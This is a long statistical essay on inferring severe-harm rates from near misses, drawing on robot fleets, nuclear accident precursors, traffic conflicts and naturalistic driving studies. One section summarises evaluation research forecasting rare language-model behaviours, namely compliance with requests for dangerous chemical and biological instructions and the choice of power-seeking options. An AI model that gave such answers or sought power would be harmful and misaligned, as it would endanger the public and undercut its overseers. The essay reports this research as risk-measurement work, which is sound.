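Suppose the fleet of 500 robots has 200 incidents in a year. In 190 of them a robot drops a light object, which causes severe harm one time in 10,000. In the other 10 an arm strikes someone at speed, which causes severe harm one time in 50. Engineers then update the software, and the next year looks like this:

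| | Dropped objects | Fast arm strikes | All incidents | Expected severe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 190 | 10 | 200 | 0.019 + 0.2 = 0.22 |
| After the update | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.008 + 0.4 = 0.41 |

Incidents halved, but the expected number of severe events nearly doubled. Applying the first year's ratio to the second year's total would have given 0.11 expected severe events, almost four times too low. If the target were one severe injury per 10 million hours, this fleet's limit would be 0.2 a year, so the robots went from roughly on target to about twice the target.

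Almost all of the estimate comes from the figure of one in 50, which engineers may not know well. If the true figure were one in 500, the expected number of severe events would rise only from 0.039 to 0.048. The update still made the robots more dangerous as long as more than about one strike in 900 is severe. Engineers can therefore compare two versions with a much rougher figure for the share of strikes that are severe than they would need to estimate the rate of severe events, provided that the update didn't change how hard the arm hits. The comparison also needs enough strikes, because two years with the same underlying rate would split 30 strikes at least as unevenly as 10 and 20 about one time in ten.

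### How American regulators score near misses at reactors

The most developed system of this kind is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The severe outcome it considers is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) describes how the programme began in the summer of 1979. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the NRC apply its risk models to real events, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made this urgent. The programme is still running, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

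The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which has three main steps:

1. **Select the event.** Power plants must by law report events such as the failure of a safety system. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid, and discard about 85% of them.
2. **Place it in an event tree.** The tree starts with something going wrong and then asks a series of questions. After a loss of grid power, for example, do the diesel generators start? Does a pump keep water over the fuel? Each answer leads to a new branch, and every path through the tree ends in either a safe reactor or core damage.
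3. **Compute the probability of core damage, given what had already failed.** Analysts set the probability of each failure that happened to 1. Equipment that worked gets its ordinary chance of failing, because its success on the day may have been luck.

If an event disturbed the reactor, the NRC scores it by the conditional probability of core damage given that event. If inspectors found broken equipment, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was broken. When both apply, the NRC uses the higher score. A second analyst reviews the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

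An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. For events that disturb the reactor, the threshold is higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't qualify. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 remained after the first screening and nine were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that had no event report.

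#### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm with gusts of probably about 130 mph damaged all six power lines supplying the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The plant's two emergency diesel generators took over. The storm also washed debris into the plant's cooling water, which clogged a strainer for one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Grid power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours, and the fuel was never damaged.

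In the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), analysts treated the loss of grid power and the clogged strainer as certain, and assumed that nobody could have restored the grid within 12 hours. The diesels had worked, so the analysts gave them their usual chance of failing. The four most likely paths to core damage, which together made up two thirds of the score, all began with both diesels failing. In the most likely path, the two main emergency water pumps then failed.

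The total came to 8 in 10,000, more than 400 times the plant's threshold for a precursor. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that this was comparatively high even though the emergency systems stayed functional and inspectors found no violations. A record of only injuries and broken rules would have left the event out.

The score is also quite uncertain. The analysts' range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 500, and it covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, not about its assumptions. The score would have been about ten times higher if the model had left out the portable pumps and generators that the crew could have brought in. The model's probabilities of human error with this equipment were placeholders that its developers had judged reasonable. Making those errors five times as likely raised the score by 135%, while making them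 one-fifth as likely lowered it by 27%.

Duane Arnold was one of only two important precursors from 2015 to 2024. Hunter found that those two events account for about 65% of the total risk from the decade's 74 precursors, so their average contribution was nearly 70 times that of the other 72. A regulator who only counted precursors would have learned little about the risk in those years.

### Does the sum of the scores predict accidents?

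Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain how individual scores become a rate. If $p_i$ is the conditional probability of core damage for precursor $i$, then

$$\text{expected core-damage accidents} \approx \sum_{i} p_i$$

and dividing by reactor-years gives the frequency. This is the first part of the formula for robots, with each event scored separately instead of by cause.

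The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check of the scores. The scores of the 41 precursors from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0, and the United States had one core-damage accident at a commercial reactor in those years, Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out. The scores of the 16 precursors since then add up to only about 0.06, and there have been no more such accidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Two events also account for 0.7 of the early total, one of them the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains the fire's score as a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

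The sum can also fall while the count rises. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969–1979 and 58 for the next two years, so the number per calendar year nearly doubled. Between the two periods, the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years to 0.16. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer failures that occurred together.

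Wheatley and colleagues combined the scores over a longer period and found that the frequency fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. They could not have found this from accidents alone, because only five commercial reactors worldwide have suffered core damage in some 15,000 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima.

Sattison nevertheless advises against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because its selection criteria and models kept changing. The NRC adds that its simpler early calculations may have exaggerated some events, while its early screening probably missed others. These changes in method probably can't explain a hundredfold fall on their own, but they could easily produce a difference of 20 or 30%. A robot maker that improves its scoring method should therefore rescore its old incidents before comparing years.

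#### Counting the same danger twice

Adding up scores can overstate the risk, because several events may be precursors of the same accident. In the speed limiter example, there are 2,000 demands a year and the limiter has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on each, so scoring every demand by that chance gives 0.2 unlimited fast movements a year. Suppose the analyst also scores broken limiters. If limiters are broken one hour in 10,000, the fleet's 2 million hours a year include 200 with a broken limiter. The policy demands too much speed once per 1,000 hours, so those 200 hours add another 0.2 expected unlimited movements. The total is then 0.4, twice the true figure, because both scores count the same coincidence of a demand and a broken limiter.

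Scoring actual accidents adds a third count. If an unlimited movement happens and the analyst scores it 1, it contributes another 0.2 a year on average. Wheatley and colleagues make this objection to the NRC's score of 1 for Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open but could have closed. The same circumstances would not lead to core damage every time. Adding Three Mile Island at 1 to the early list of significant precursors would double the list's total.

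Statisticians have proposed several corrections to the plain sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares it with three alternatives, named after Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, on data from 1990 to 1993. The paper describes the plain sum as biased upwards, but only on theoretical grounds, because nobody knows the true frequency of core damage. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) compares several estimators in a simulation, where researchers set the true frequency themselves, to help decide which suit practical use.

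The NRC's guidance covers a related mistake. Its models already include the chance that a generator is out for maintenance, so an analyst who also marks the generator as unavailable for the seven days it was actually out would count the maintenance twice. To avoid this, the analyst must set the chance of maintenance to zero for the remaining days. For a robot fleet, the simplest way to avoid double counting is to score only one event in each sequence, such as the demand for speed, and to use data on broken limiters only to estimate the probability that the limiter fails.

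#### Accidents missing from the tree

Double counting makes the total too high, and missing sequences have the opposite effect. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of American precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010 followed paths missing from the NRC's models. Sattison reports that the 1990 analysis scored 28 precursors and left out 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or their incident reports lacked information.

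This would probably be worse for robots. To score the times a Cruise taxi pulled over harmlessly after a bump, an analyst would have needed a branch for a person lying under the car, and anybody who had thought of that branch would have changed the software. Missing branches therefore belong in $u$, along with severe-only causes, and careful scoring does not reduce them. Some will show up as incidents that fit nowhere in the tree, so a robot maker should count those incidents.

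Reactors also have advantages that robots lack. American plants must report events, and because inspectors work on site, Sattison considers compliance virtually complete. Engineers have built detailed models of each plant. The one for Leibstadt in Switzerland includes 21,730 basic events, such as a component failing or an operator making a mistake, and has more than 10,000 pages of documentation. No company could produce such a model for a robot whose software changes every ten weeks. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that simpler, generic models could give estimates to within an order of magnitude for many reactors, which seems a more realistic standard for robots.

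### Serious potential in ordinary workplaces

Factories and mines rarely have event trees, but many companies review incidents to judge whether they could reasonably have killed or permanently disabled somebody. A hammer that falls ten metres and lands beside a worker would qualify. In Krause's research, about a fifth of recorded injuries had this potential.

A NIOSH study of near misses at quarries used more than two categories. Of 249 reports, 167 were valid, and about 94 of those (56%) were rated high or critical. This doesn't contradict Krause's lower figure, because he looked at injuries, which include many sprains, whereas workers who file a near-miss report probably do so because the event frightened them. Like a severity ratio, the share with serious potential depends on which events get recorded. It can also rise because reviewers have become stricter.

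These reviews improve on a plain count by focusing attention on the most dangerous incidents instead of the most common ones. They can't produce a rate of severe harm, since "high" is not a probability. If each of the 94 quarry reports had a one-in-100 chance of ending in severe harm, the expected number of severe cases would be nearly one. At one in 10,000, it would be less than 0.01. A "high" rating could plausibly mean either, so the companies should use it as a warning and not as a substitute for data on severe harm.

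### Where could a robot's conditional severities come from?

A robot maker would have to replace "high" with a number. For a fast swing of the arm, it could multiply the chance that someone was within reach, the chance that the arm would hit a person within reach, and the chance that a hit would cause severe harm. With hypothetical values of 5%, 20% and 2%, a fast swing in an empty room scores one in 5,000. If someone was within reach and the arm missed, the first value becomes 100% and the score rises to one in 250. This follows the NRC's rule of treating whatever went wrong as certain while giving whatever went right its usual probability.

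Conditional severity can be calculated directly from injury records by dividing the number of severe cases by the number of all cases of the same kind. In Ohio's robot-related claims, 7 of 1,076, or one in 154, ended in death or permanent inability to work. If workers filed claims for only a tenth of their less severe injuries, the true figure would be about one in 1,500. Sorting the records by cause makes them more relevant to a particular near miss but leaves very few cases. One severe injury among 50 recorded arm strikes is compatible with a true value anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in nine.

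Impact tests are probably the best evidence of what a blow does to the body, because engineers can repeat the same speed and shape of contact many times. Tests on pigs' feet have produced injury probabilities for hands and fingers. These probabilities are less reliable for older people and children, who may be injured more easily. They also cover injuries that aren't severe, such as a broken finger that heals. The tests can't measure how often a robot arm hits a finger rather than an eye, so a maker that tested only hands could miss most of the danger.

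**Simulation** can supply that missing information by repeating each recorded swing with thousands of simulated people placed around the robot. As with the replay of operator interventions, the score depends on how the simulated people behave. For example, doubling the time they spend leaning over the table might double the score. Simulated forces are also least reliable for short impacts, which matter most here.

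The maker must estimate any remaining probabilities by **judgement**, such as the chance that a technician ignores an alarm. These guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the Duane Arnold analysis shows how much a few of them can affect the result, even in a mature model. The maker can at least publish each guess and recalculate the total with higher and lower values, as the NRC did.

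Errors in the separate factors multiply. If each of three factors could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about seven in either direction. If all three were off by three in the same direction, the product would be off by 27. With an error of seven, the estimate for the fleet after its update could be anywhere from 0.06 to about 2.7 severe events a year, against a target of 0.2. That range is too wide to show that the robots are safe enough, even before adding $u$. But fast strikes contribute 50 times as much to the estimate as dropped objects do, so engineers who decided to work on the strikes first would be wrong only if the relative severity of the two were off by more than a factor of 50.

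## Can measurements of near misses be extrapolated to severe harm?

Some incidents come with a measurement, such as the peak force of a contact or the time left before a collision, which offers an alternative to multiplying guessed factors when connecting near misses with severe harm. If a log contains many contacts at 100 newtons, fewer at 150 and a handful at 200, an engineer can continue the trend and estimate how many to expect at 300. The branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation is called *extreme value theory*. It is a standard tool in meteorology, hydrology and finance, and road safety researchers have adopted it more recently.

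### How the extrapolation works

The engineer picks a high threshold $u$, ignores every event below it, and looks at how far the others went over. Under fairly general conditions, and if the threshold is high enough, these excesses nearly follow one family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*, whatever the smaller events look like. For an event $X$ above the threshold, the probability that it goes over by more than $y$ is

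$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale, $\sigma$, determines how quickly events become rarer just above the threshold, and the shape, $\xi$, determines how that rate changes at higher forces. If the shape is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and the number of events falls by the same proportion with every extra newton. If the shape is positive, the decline slows and very hard contacts remain possible. If it is negative, the decline speeds up, and there is a maximum force that no contact can exceed.

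Suppose the fleet of 500 robots logs 1,000 contacts above 100 newtons in five years, or 10 million robot-hours. The scale is 20 newtons, and the engineers assume that severe harm begins at 300 newtons, which is 200 above the threshold. The expected number of severe contacts is then

$$1{,}000\times\left(1+\frac{200\,\xi}{20}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

A shape of 0 gives $1{,}000\,e^{-10}$, or 0.05 severe contacts per 10 million hours, well below the target of one severe injury in that time. A shape of 0.2 gives $1{,}000\times 3^{-5}$, or 4.1, about four times the target. At a shape of −0.1 the bracket is zero, so the hardest possible contact is exactly 300 newtons and the formula predicts no severe contacts.

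These three shapes are almost the same close to the threshold, and under any of them between 60% and 65% of the contacts would fall between 100 and 120 newtons. They separate only among the few hardest contacts, so telling them apart takes a lot of data. In a large sample of $n$ contacts above the threshold, the standard error of the fitted shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. The last column of the table lists the number of contacts needed, by this formula, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from shape 0.

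| Shape | Expected contacts above 200 N | Expected contacts above 300 N | Contacts above 100 N needed to rule out shape 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 740 |
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.05 | |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.30 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 0.98 | 830 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 4.1 | 220 |

With a log of 1,000 contacts, we can therefore easily distinguish a shape of 0 from 0.2, but not from 0.05, although 0.05 predicts more than six times as many severe contacts as 0. If the true shape is 0, then even allowing for error in the estimated scale, predictions from such logs would mostly range from less than 0.001 to about 0.3 severe contacts per 1,000, which would still meet the target. But if the software changes every ten weeks, each version has only about 40 contacts above the threshold. The fitted shape could then easily be 0.3 too high or too low, and a shape of 0.3 predicts almost 10 severe contacts per 1,000.

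The prediction also depends on the force at which severe harm begins. If that force is 250 newtons instead of 300, as it might be for a more fragile part of the body, the expected number with a shape parameter of 0 rises from 0.05 to 0.55.

### Predicting crashes at intersections

Traffic researchers have the most experience with this method, because they can compare its predictions with police records. They usually measure time instead of force. *Time to collision* is the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is two seconds from a collision. *Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Zero on either measure means a crash, and they extrapolate from short times to zero.

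Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, developed the approach for right-angle collisions at signalised intersections in Indiana. They filmed each intersection for eight hours and measured the post-encroachment times by hand, frame by frame, because automatic video detection was not accurate enough. They needed no crash records to fit the model and used four years of them only to check it.

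At seven of the twelve intersections, the prediction fell within the range of chance variation around the recorded number of crashes. About eleven would have done so if every prediction had been exactly right. One prediction was 387 collisions in four years. The plot of the results, reproduced by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, omits that intersection, and its scale ends at 50. Songchitruksa and Tarko attribute the large errors to the short observation period. Their simulations suggest that a few weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts, but this assumes that the model is right.

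Jonasson and colleagues describe another test, on a 2.3-mile stretch of an American highway. Researchers recorded how close instrumented cars came to the road edge on 117 trips and predicted 12 departures from the road a year. The stretch actually had 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. Some cars that leave the road presumably don't crash, so the prediction may have been off by less than a factor of seven.

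#### A learned driver that crashes differently

Planners who want to know how dangerous an intersection will be before it is built have to simulate the near misses. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested this approach on five existing intersections in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the shortest times to collision, either for each hour separately or for all five hours together. The table shows four of the intersections.

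| Recorded crashes per year | Predicted from near misses, hours fitted separately | Predicted from near misses, hours pooled | Crashes in the simulation, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| 2.67 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

With separate fits, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded rates. Those intervals are wide because police recorded only 17 crashes at the five intersections in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals, though with a larger average error. Pooling the hours gave the model more data, but only three predictions then fell within the intervals. At one intersection, the same simulated traffic gave 1.79 crashes a year or 0.01, depending on how it was grouped.

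The calculation may also contain an error. The formula in the paper multiplies the probability that a near miss becomes a crash by the number of hours in a year, but not by the number of near misses per hour. Applying this formula to the published parameters roughly reproduces the pooled predictions. If Liu and colleagues calculated them this way, the correct predictions would be many times higher, and the good agreement with police records would be partly luck.

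The last column is more important for robots. At the third intersection in the table, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five hours, a rate of 47,304 crashes a year, while extrapolating from their near misses gave two to four a year. Correcting the formula would close that gap only if there had been around 11,000 near misses an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that the driving model's training data contained many near misses but almost no crashes, so the model copies how people get out of trouble but can't realistically reproduce how they fail to. They consider this a defect of the simulator. For someone evaluating a learned policy, the driving model is an example of a policy whose near misses look human but whose crashes have other causes.

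Liu and colleagues also tried two rule-based driving models with default settings. These never crashed, and the predictions from their near misses were either zero or invalid. Other researchers have obtained usable predictions from rule-based models after adjusting them to recordings of the intersection being studied.

### Near-crashes and serious crashes

A correct estimate of the number of crashes does not show how many are serious, because time to collision reaches zero in a parking-lot scrape as well as in a fatal crash. The best-known data on this come from the 100-Car Study, in which American researchers installed cameras and sensors in 100 cars for about a year. They defined a near-crash as a situation in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. They counted any contact that transferred measurable energy as a crash.

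Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, compared 69 crashes with 761 near-crashes. A driver's expected number of crashes rose by a factor of 1.23 with each additional near-crash, but the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, the road surface and whether the road was straight. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made estimates of the danger of a driver's behaviour more precise, but the estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. Guo and colleagues recommend using near-crashes in small studies and treating the estimated danger as a lower bound.

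Drivers reacted to the threat in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. The difference was greater in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash is defined as requiring an evasive manoeuvre. A driver who is looking at his phone and misses the car in front by luck is not counted, although his case most resembles the crashes. Similarly, if only protective stops counted as near misses, a robot's record would omit the cases where it failed to react and avoided harm by luck.

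Jonasson and colleagues applied extreme value theory to the same study. Of 384 near-crashes in which a driver nearly hit the car ahead, 29 had radar data good enough for measuring the time to collision. The fitted distribution predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but there were 14. Such a narrow interval is hard to believe with only 29 measurements, but even its upper end is more than 150 times too low. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, whereas the measured near-crashes happened at higher speeds, so the crashes may well have been mostly slow bumps that were less dangerous than the near-crashes.

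Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects to using near-crashes and similar events to study serious crashes. He argues that serious crashes differ from minor ones, and that near-crashes differ even from minor crashes. In the 100-Car data, 54% of crashes but only 8% of near-crashes involved a single vehicle, and only 12 of the 69 crashes were reported to the police. He accepts that a driver's near-crashes help predict that driver's crashes, especially trivial ones, but not that near-crashes and crashes have the same causes.

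His main example is tired truck drivers. The table compares 915 safety-critical events recorded in trucks, such as hard braking, with a national sample of truck crashes that injured or killed somebody.

| | Safety-critical events | Injury and fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Truck took no avoiding action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck about to hit, or hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
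| Truck driver at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |

In another study that Knipling cites, truck drivers were 1.9 times as likely to have a safety-critical event when observers rated them as less tired. An evaluator who relied on such events could conclude that tiredness makes drivers safer. Tired drivers brake and swerve less, and a sleeping driver does neither until he leaves the road.

Knipling's objection is strongest against mixed collections of events, whose composition depends on which triggers the researchers chose. He accepts that hard braking can be used to study collisions with the vehicle ahead. He recommends choosing triggers to match the serious crashes of interest, then weighting the events until their circumstances match those of the crashes. This method requires a good sample of serious accidents, which robot makers, unlike truck researchers, don't have.

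More recent studies try to select near-crashes that resemble crashes. The Virginia Tech study *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* graded near-crashes by severity and found that those of high and moderate severity were useful for modelling crash risk. The threshold in extreme value theory similarly excludes the mildest events.

#### Automated vehicles

*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) proposes extreme value theory for driverless cars, because proving their safety by distance alone would require driving extremely long distances. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) uses a 250,000 km field test to check the precision of such estimates, which engineers need to do before trusting them.

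Much of the work since then uses recordings from automated vehicles, whose sensors record everyone around them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews studies from 2025 and 2026 that estimate short-term crash risk from these recordings. Some of these studies include near misses with fixed roadside objects, which begins to fill the gap in single-vehicle events that Knipling describes. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis and Zhou, 2025) lets the parameters of the distribution differ between groups of sites along a road, which should help if the same kind of near miss is more dangerous in some places than in others.

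Salah and colleagues also warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still track vehicles too unsteadily for anyone to identify conflicts. Such errors matter more for extrapolation than for an ordinary count, because a method that keeps only the most extreme readings also keeps the worst sensor errors. A few false readings of 250 newtons among 1,000 contacts could considerably change the shape of the fitted distribution.

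### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Companies that release language models have the same problem as robot makers. They can test thousands of questions, but users will send billions, and a harmful answer may appear only then. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to get a measurement out of answers that look harmless. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of complying. They measured this chance, $p$, for each test question and converted it into a score:

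$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one question in $n$ exceeds. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a linear relationship between $\psi_n$ and $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fitted the line's constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to larger numbers of questions. This assumes a shape of 0 for the scores. The assumption removes most of the uncertainty from estimating the shape, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on it. In the robot example, the same assumption alone would make the forecast 0.05 severe contacts rather than 4.1.

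They then compared the forecasts with outcomes. One experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 new questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

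The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions were much closer. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, or 0.14 when no test case had reached a probability of one half.

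These results are better than most of those from traffic, probably for two reasons. First, the test questions and the later ones came from the same source, so only the number of questions changed. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users start asking different things. Second, the measurement is the probability of the harmful answer itself, so a near miss and a failure differ only in how likely that answer is, whereas a contact of 120 newtons is a different kind of event from a crushed hand.

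*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst question among many unseen ones. It used 30% of its 7,725 questions, which were paraphrases of 309 originals, to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. Extrapolating to little more than twice as many questions is a much easier test than forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000.

Robot engineers who score recorded swings with simulated people would already have such a measurement, a probability of severe contact for each scene. They could extrapolate the highest of these probabilities in the same way.

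### When severe events belong to a different tail

According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), extreme value theory assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed levels. For the robot fleet, this means that 300-newton contacts must arise in the same way as 120-newton contacts, only more rarely, so that both belong to the same tail of one distribution.

This assumption fails if the robot has a separate force limiter. Suppose the limiter keeps nearly all contacts below 200 newtons. The fitted shape will probably be negative, and the formula may predict that contacts above 300 newtons are impossible. But all 1,000 contacts happened while the limiter was working. If it fails, force will depend on the arm's motors and speed, and the log has no data on that. A fitted maximum well below what the arm can physically deliver is a reason to test the limiter,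 because harder contacts could still happen without it.

Other patterns in the log can suggest that the tail contains more than one kind of event. If the generalised Pareto distribution fits, the average excess over the threshold follows a straight line as the threshold rises. At shape 0 it stays at 20 newtons, and at shape 0.2 it grows from 25 newtons above a threshold of 100 to 50 above a threshold of 200. A bend or jump in the line suggests that a different kind of event takes over at higher forces. Gaps and several separate peaks in the distribution are also warning signs. When Liu and colleagues' rule-based models gave invalid predictions, the distributions were irregular in this way.

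Engineers can also sort the contacts by cause. If most contacts between 100 and 150 newtons are brushes against a passing elbow, and most of those above 200 involve a hand between the arm and a table, they can learn little about the hand contacts from the elbow contacts. They would then have to fit each cause separately, as when scoring incidents by cause, but with fewer contacts for each fit. The circumstances matter too. Hard contacts that happen mainly with one tool or at one site are comparable to crashes in stop-and-go traffic.

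The most direct check is to predict the number of events at a level where some have already happened. For example, the engineers could fit a model to the contacts from the first three years and predict how many contacts in the next two would exceed 200 newtons. An accurate prediction would support the model up to 200 newtons but not necessarily up to 300. Waymo's airbag crashes matched the prediction from its injury crashes almost perfectly, but its serious crashes did not.

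All of these checks can miss a rare cause. Suppose 998 of the 1,000 contacts follow the curve with shape 0 and a scale of 20 newtons, and the other two come from a fault that makes the arm push much harder, with a scale of 200 newtons. The expected number of contacts above 200 newtons rises only from 6.7 to 7.9, too small a change to notice. The expected number of severe contacts rises from 0.05 to 0.78, or 17 times as many.

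## How much testing can minor incidents save?

Suppose that in one year, or 2 million hours, the fleet of 500 robots causes 200 minor injuries, such as bruises and small cuts, and no severe ones. The target is still one severe injury per 10 million hours, or 0.1 per million. We can calculate in three steps how much the 200 injuries help show that the robots meet the target.

### From 200 bruises to a safety claim

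In the most favourable case, the engineers know that the severity ratio is 1,000 minor injuries to one severe. The fleet's 100 minor injuries per million hours then imply 0.1 severe ones, which is exactly the target. The only uncertainty is chance variation in the count, about 14% either way. To measure the severe rate this precisely by counting severe injuries, the engineers would need 200 of them, and a fleet that just met the target would take 1,000 years to cause that many. With the known ratio, a fleet with 176 minor injuries instead of 200 would have demonstrated the target at 95% confidence in one year.

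In practice, the ratio of minor to severe injuries is uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 300 to 3,000, the estimated severe injury rate ranges from 0.03 per million hours, a third of the target, to 0.33, more than three times the target. Counting more minor injuries hardly narrows this range. If 300 and 3,000 are the ends of a 95% interval, the highest plausible severe injury rate is about 12 times the lowest after 20 minor injuries, 10.2 times after 200, and 10 times after 20,000.

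The estimate also leaves out severe-only causes, which don't produce bruises. The evidence about them is the 2 million hours without a severe injury. By the rule of three, the upper bound on severe harm from all causes is then 1.5 per million hours, 15 times the target. If shared causes account for 0.1 per million hours, severe-only causes could still account for up to 1.4, and recording more minor injuries wouldn't lower that figure.

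Suppose the engineers know the ratio and have shown that shared causes produce only 0.05 severe injuries per million hours. That leaves an allowance of 0.05 for severe-only causes, and showing that they stay below it takes 60 million clean hours. If the engineers ignored the minor injuries, they would need only 30 million, because clean hours are evidence about every cause at once. Unless the maker has other evidence about severe-only causes, its minor injuries don't reduce the testing needed.

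### How the answer depends on prior beliefs

A Bayesian calculation combines these uncertainties. Let $m$ be the rate of minor injuries, $\rho$ the severity ratio, $u$ the rate of severe injuries from severe-only causes, and $s$ the share of all severe injuries that come from those causes. The total rate of severe injuries is

$$R = \frac{m}{\rho} + u = \frac{m/\rho}{1-s}$$

Before the year begins, the engineers state how probable they consider each value of $\rho$ and $s$ (the prior). They then weight each combination by its chance of producing a year without a severe injury, $e^{-RT}$. That chance is 26% if the ratio is 300 and half of severe harm comes from severe-only causes, and 94% if the ratio is 3,000 and there are no severe-only causes. A year without a severe injury therefore shifts the odds towards the safer combination, but only by a factor of about 3.5.

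The table shows the resulting probability that the fleet meets its target, given the same 200 minor injuries and the same clean year in every cell. Each range for the ratio is a 95% interval, and all shares within a column's range are equally likely before the data are considered.

| Prior belief about the ratio | No severe-only causes | Share between 0 and 50% | Share between 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
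| Exactly 1,000 | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| 300 to 3,000 | 52% | 34% | 24% |
| 3,000 to 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 92% |

An evaluator can get almost any answer by choosing the prior. The middle row can also be misleading. When severe-only causes are possible, its greater uncertainty about the ratio makes the robots look safer than they do in the top row. This is because a ratio of exactly 1,000 uses up the whole target, while a range leaves some chance that the ratio is much higher.

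Putting a prior on the share has the further weakness of assuming that severe-only harm rises and falls with minor injuries. If padding the arm halves the bruises, the formula wrongly halves $u$ as well. It is safer to put a prior on $u$ itself and support it with evidence unrelated to bruises.

#### Learning the ratio takes severe injuries

The engineers could replace their prior on the ratio with data, but only by observing severe injuries. The table assumes that the best estimate of the ratio is 1,000 and that the fleet is exactly on target.

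| Severe injuries observed | 95% range for the ratio | Time for the fleet to accumulate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 to 39,500 | 5 years |
| 4 | 390 to 3,700 | 20 years |
| 10 | 540 to 2,100 | 50 years |
| 100 | 820 to 1,230 | 500 years |

Four severe injuries give a range about as wide as the one from 300 to 3,000. By the time the fleet has caused them, it has run longer than it would have taken to demonstrate the target directly with no severe injuries.

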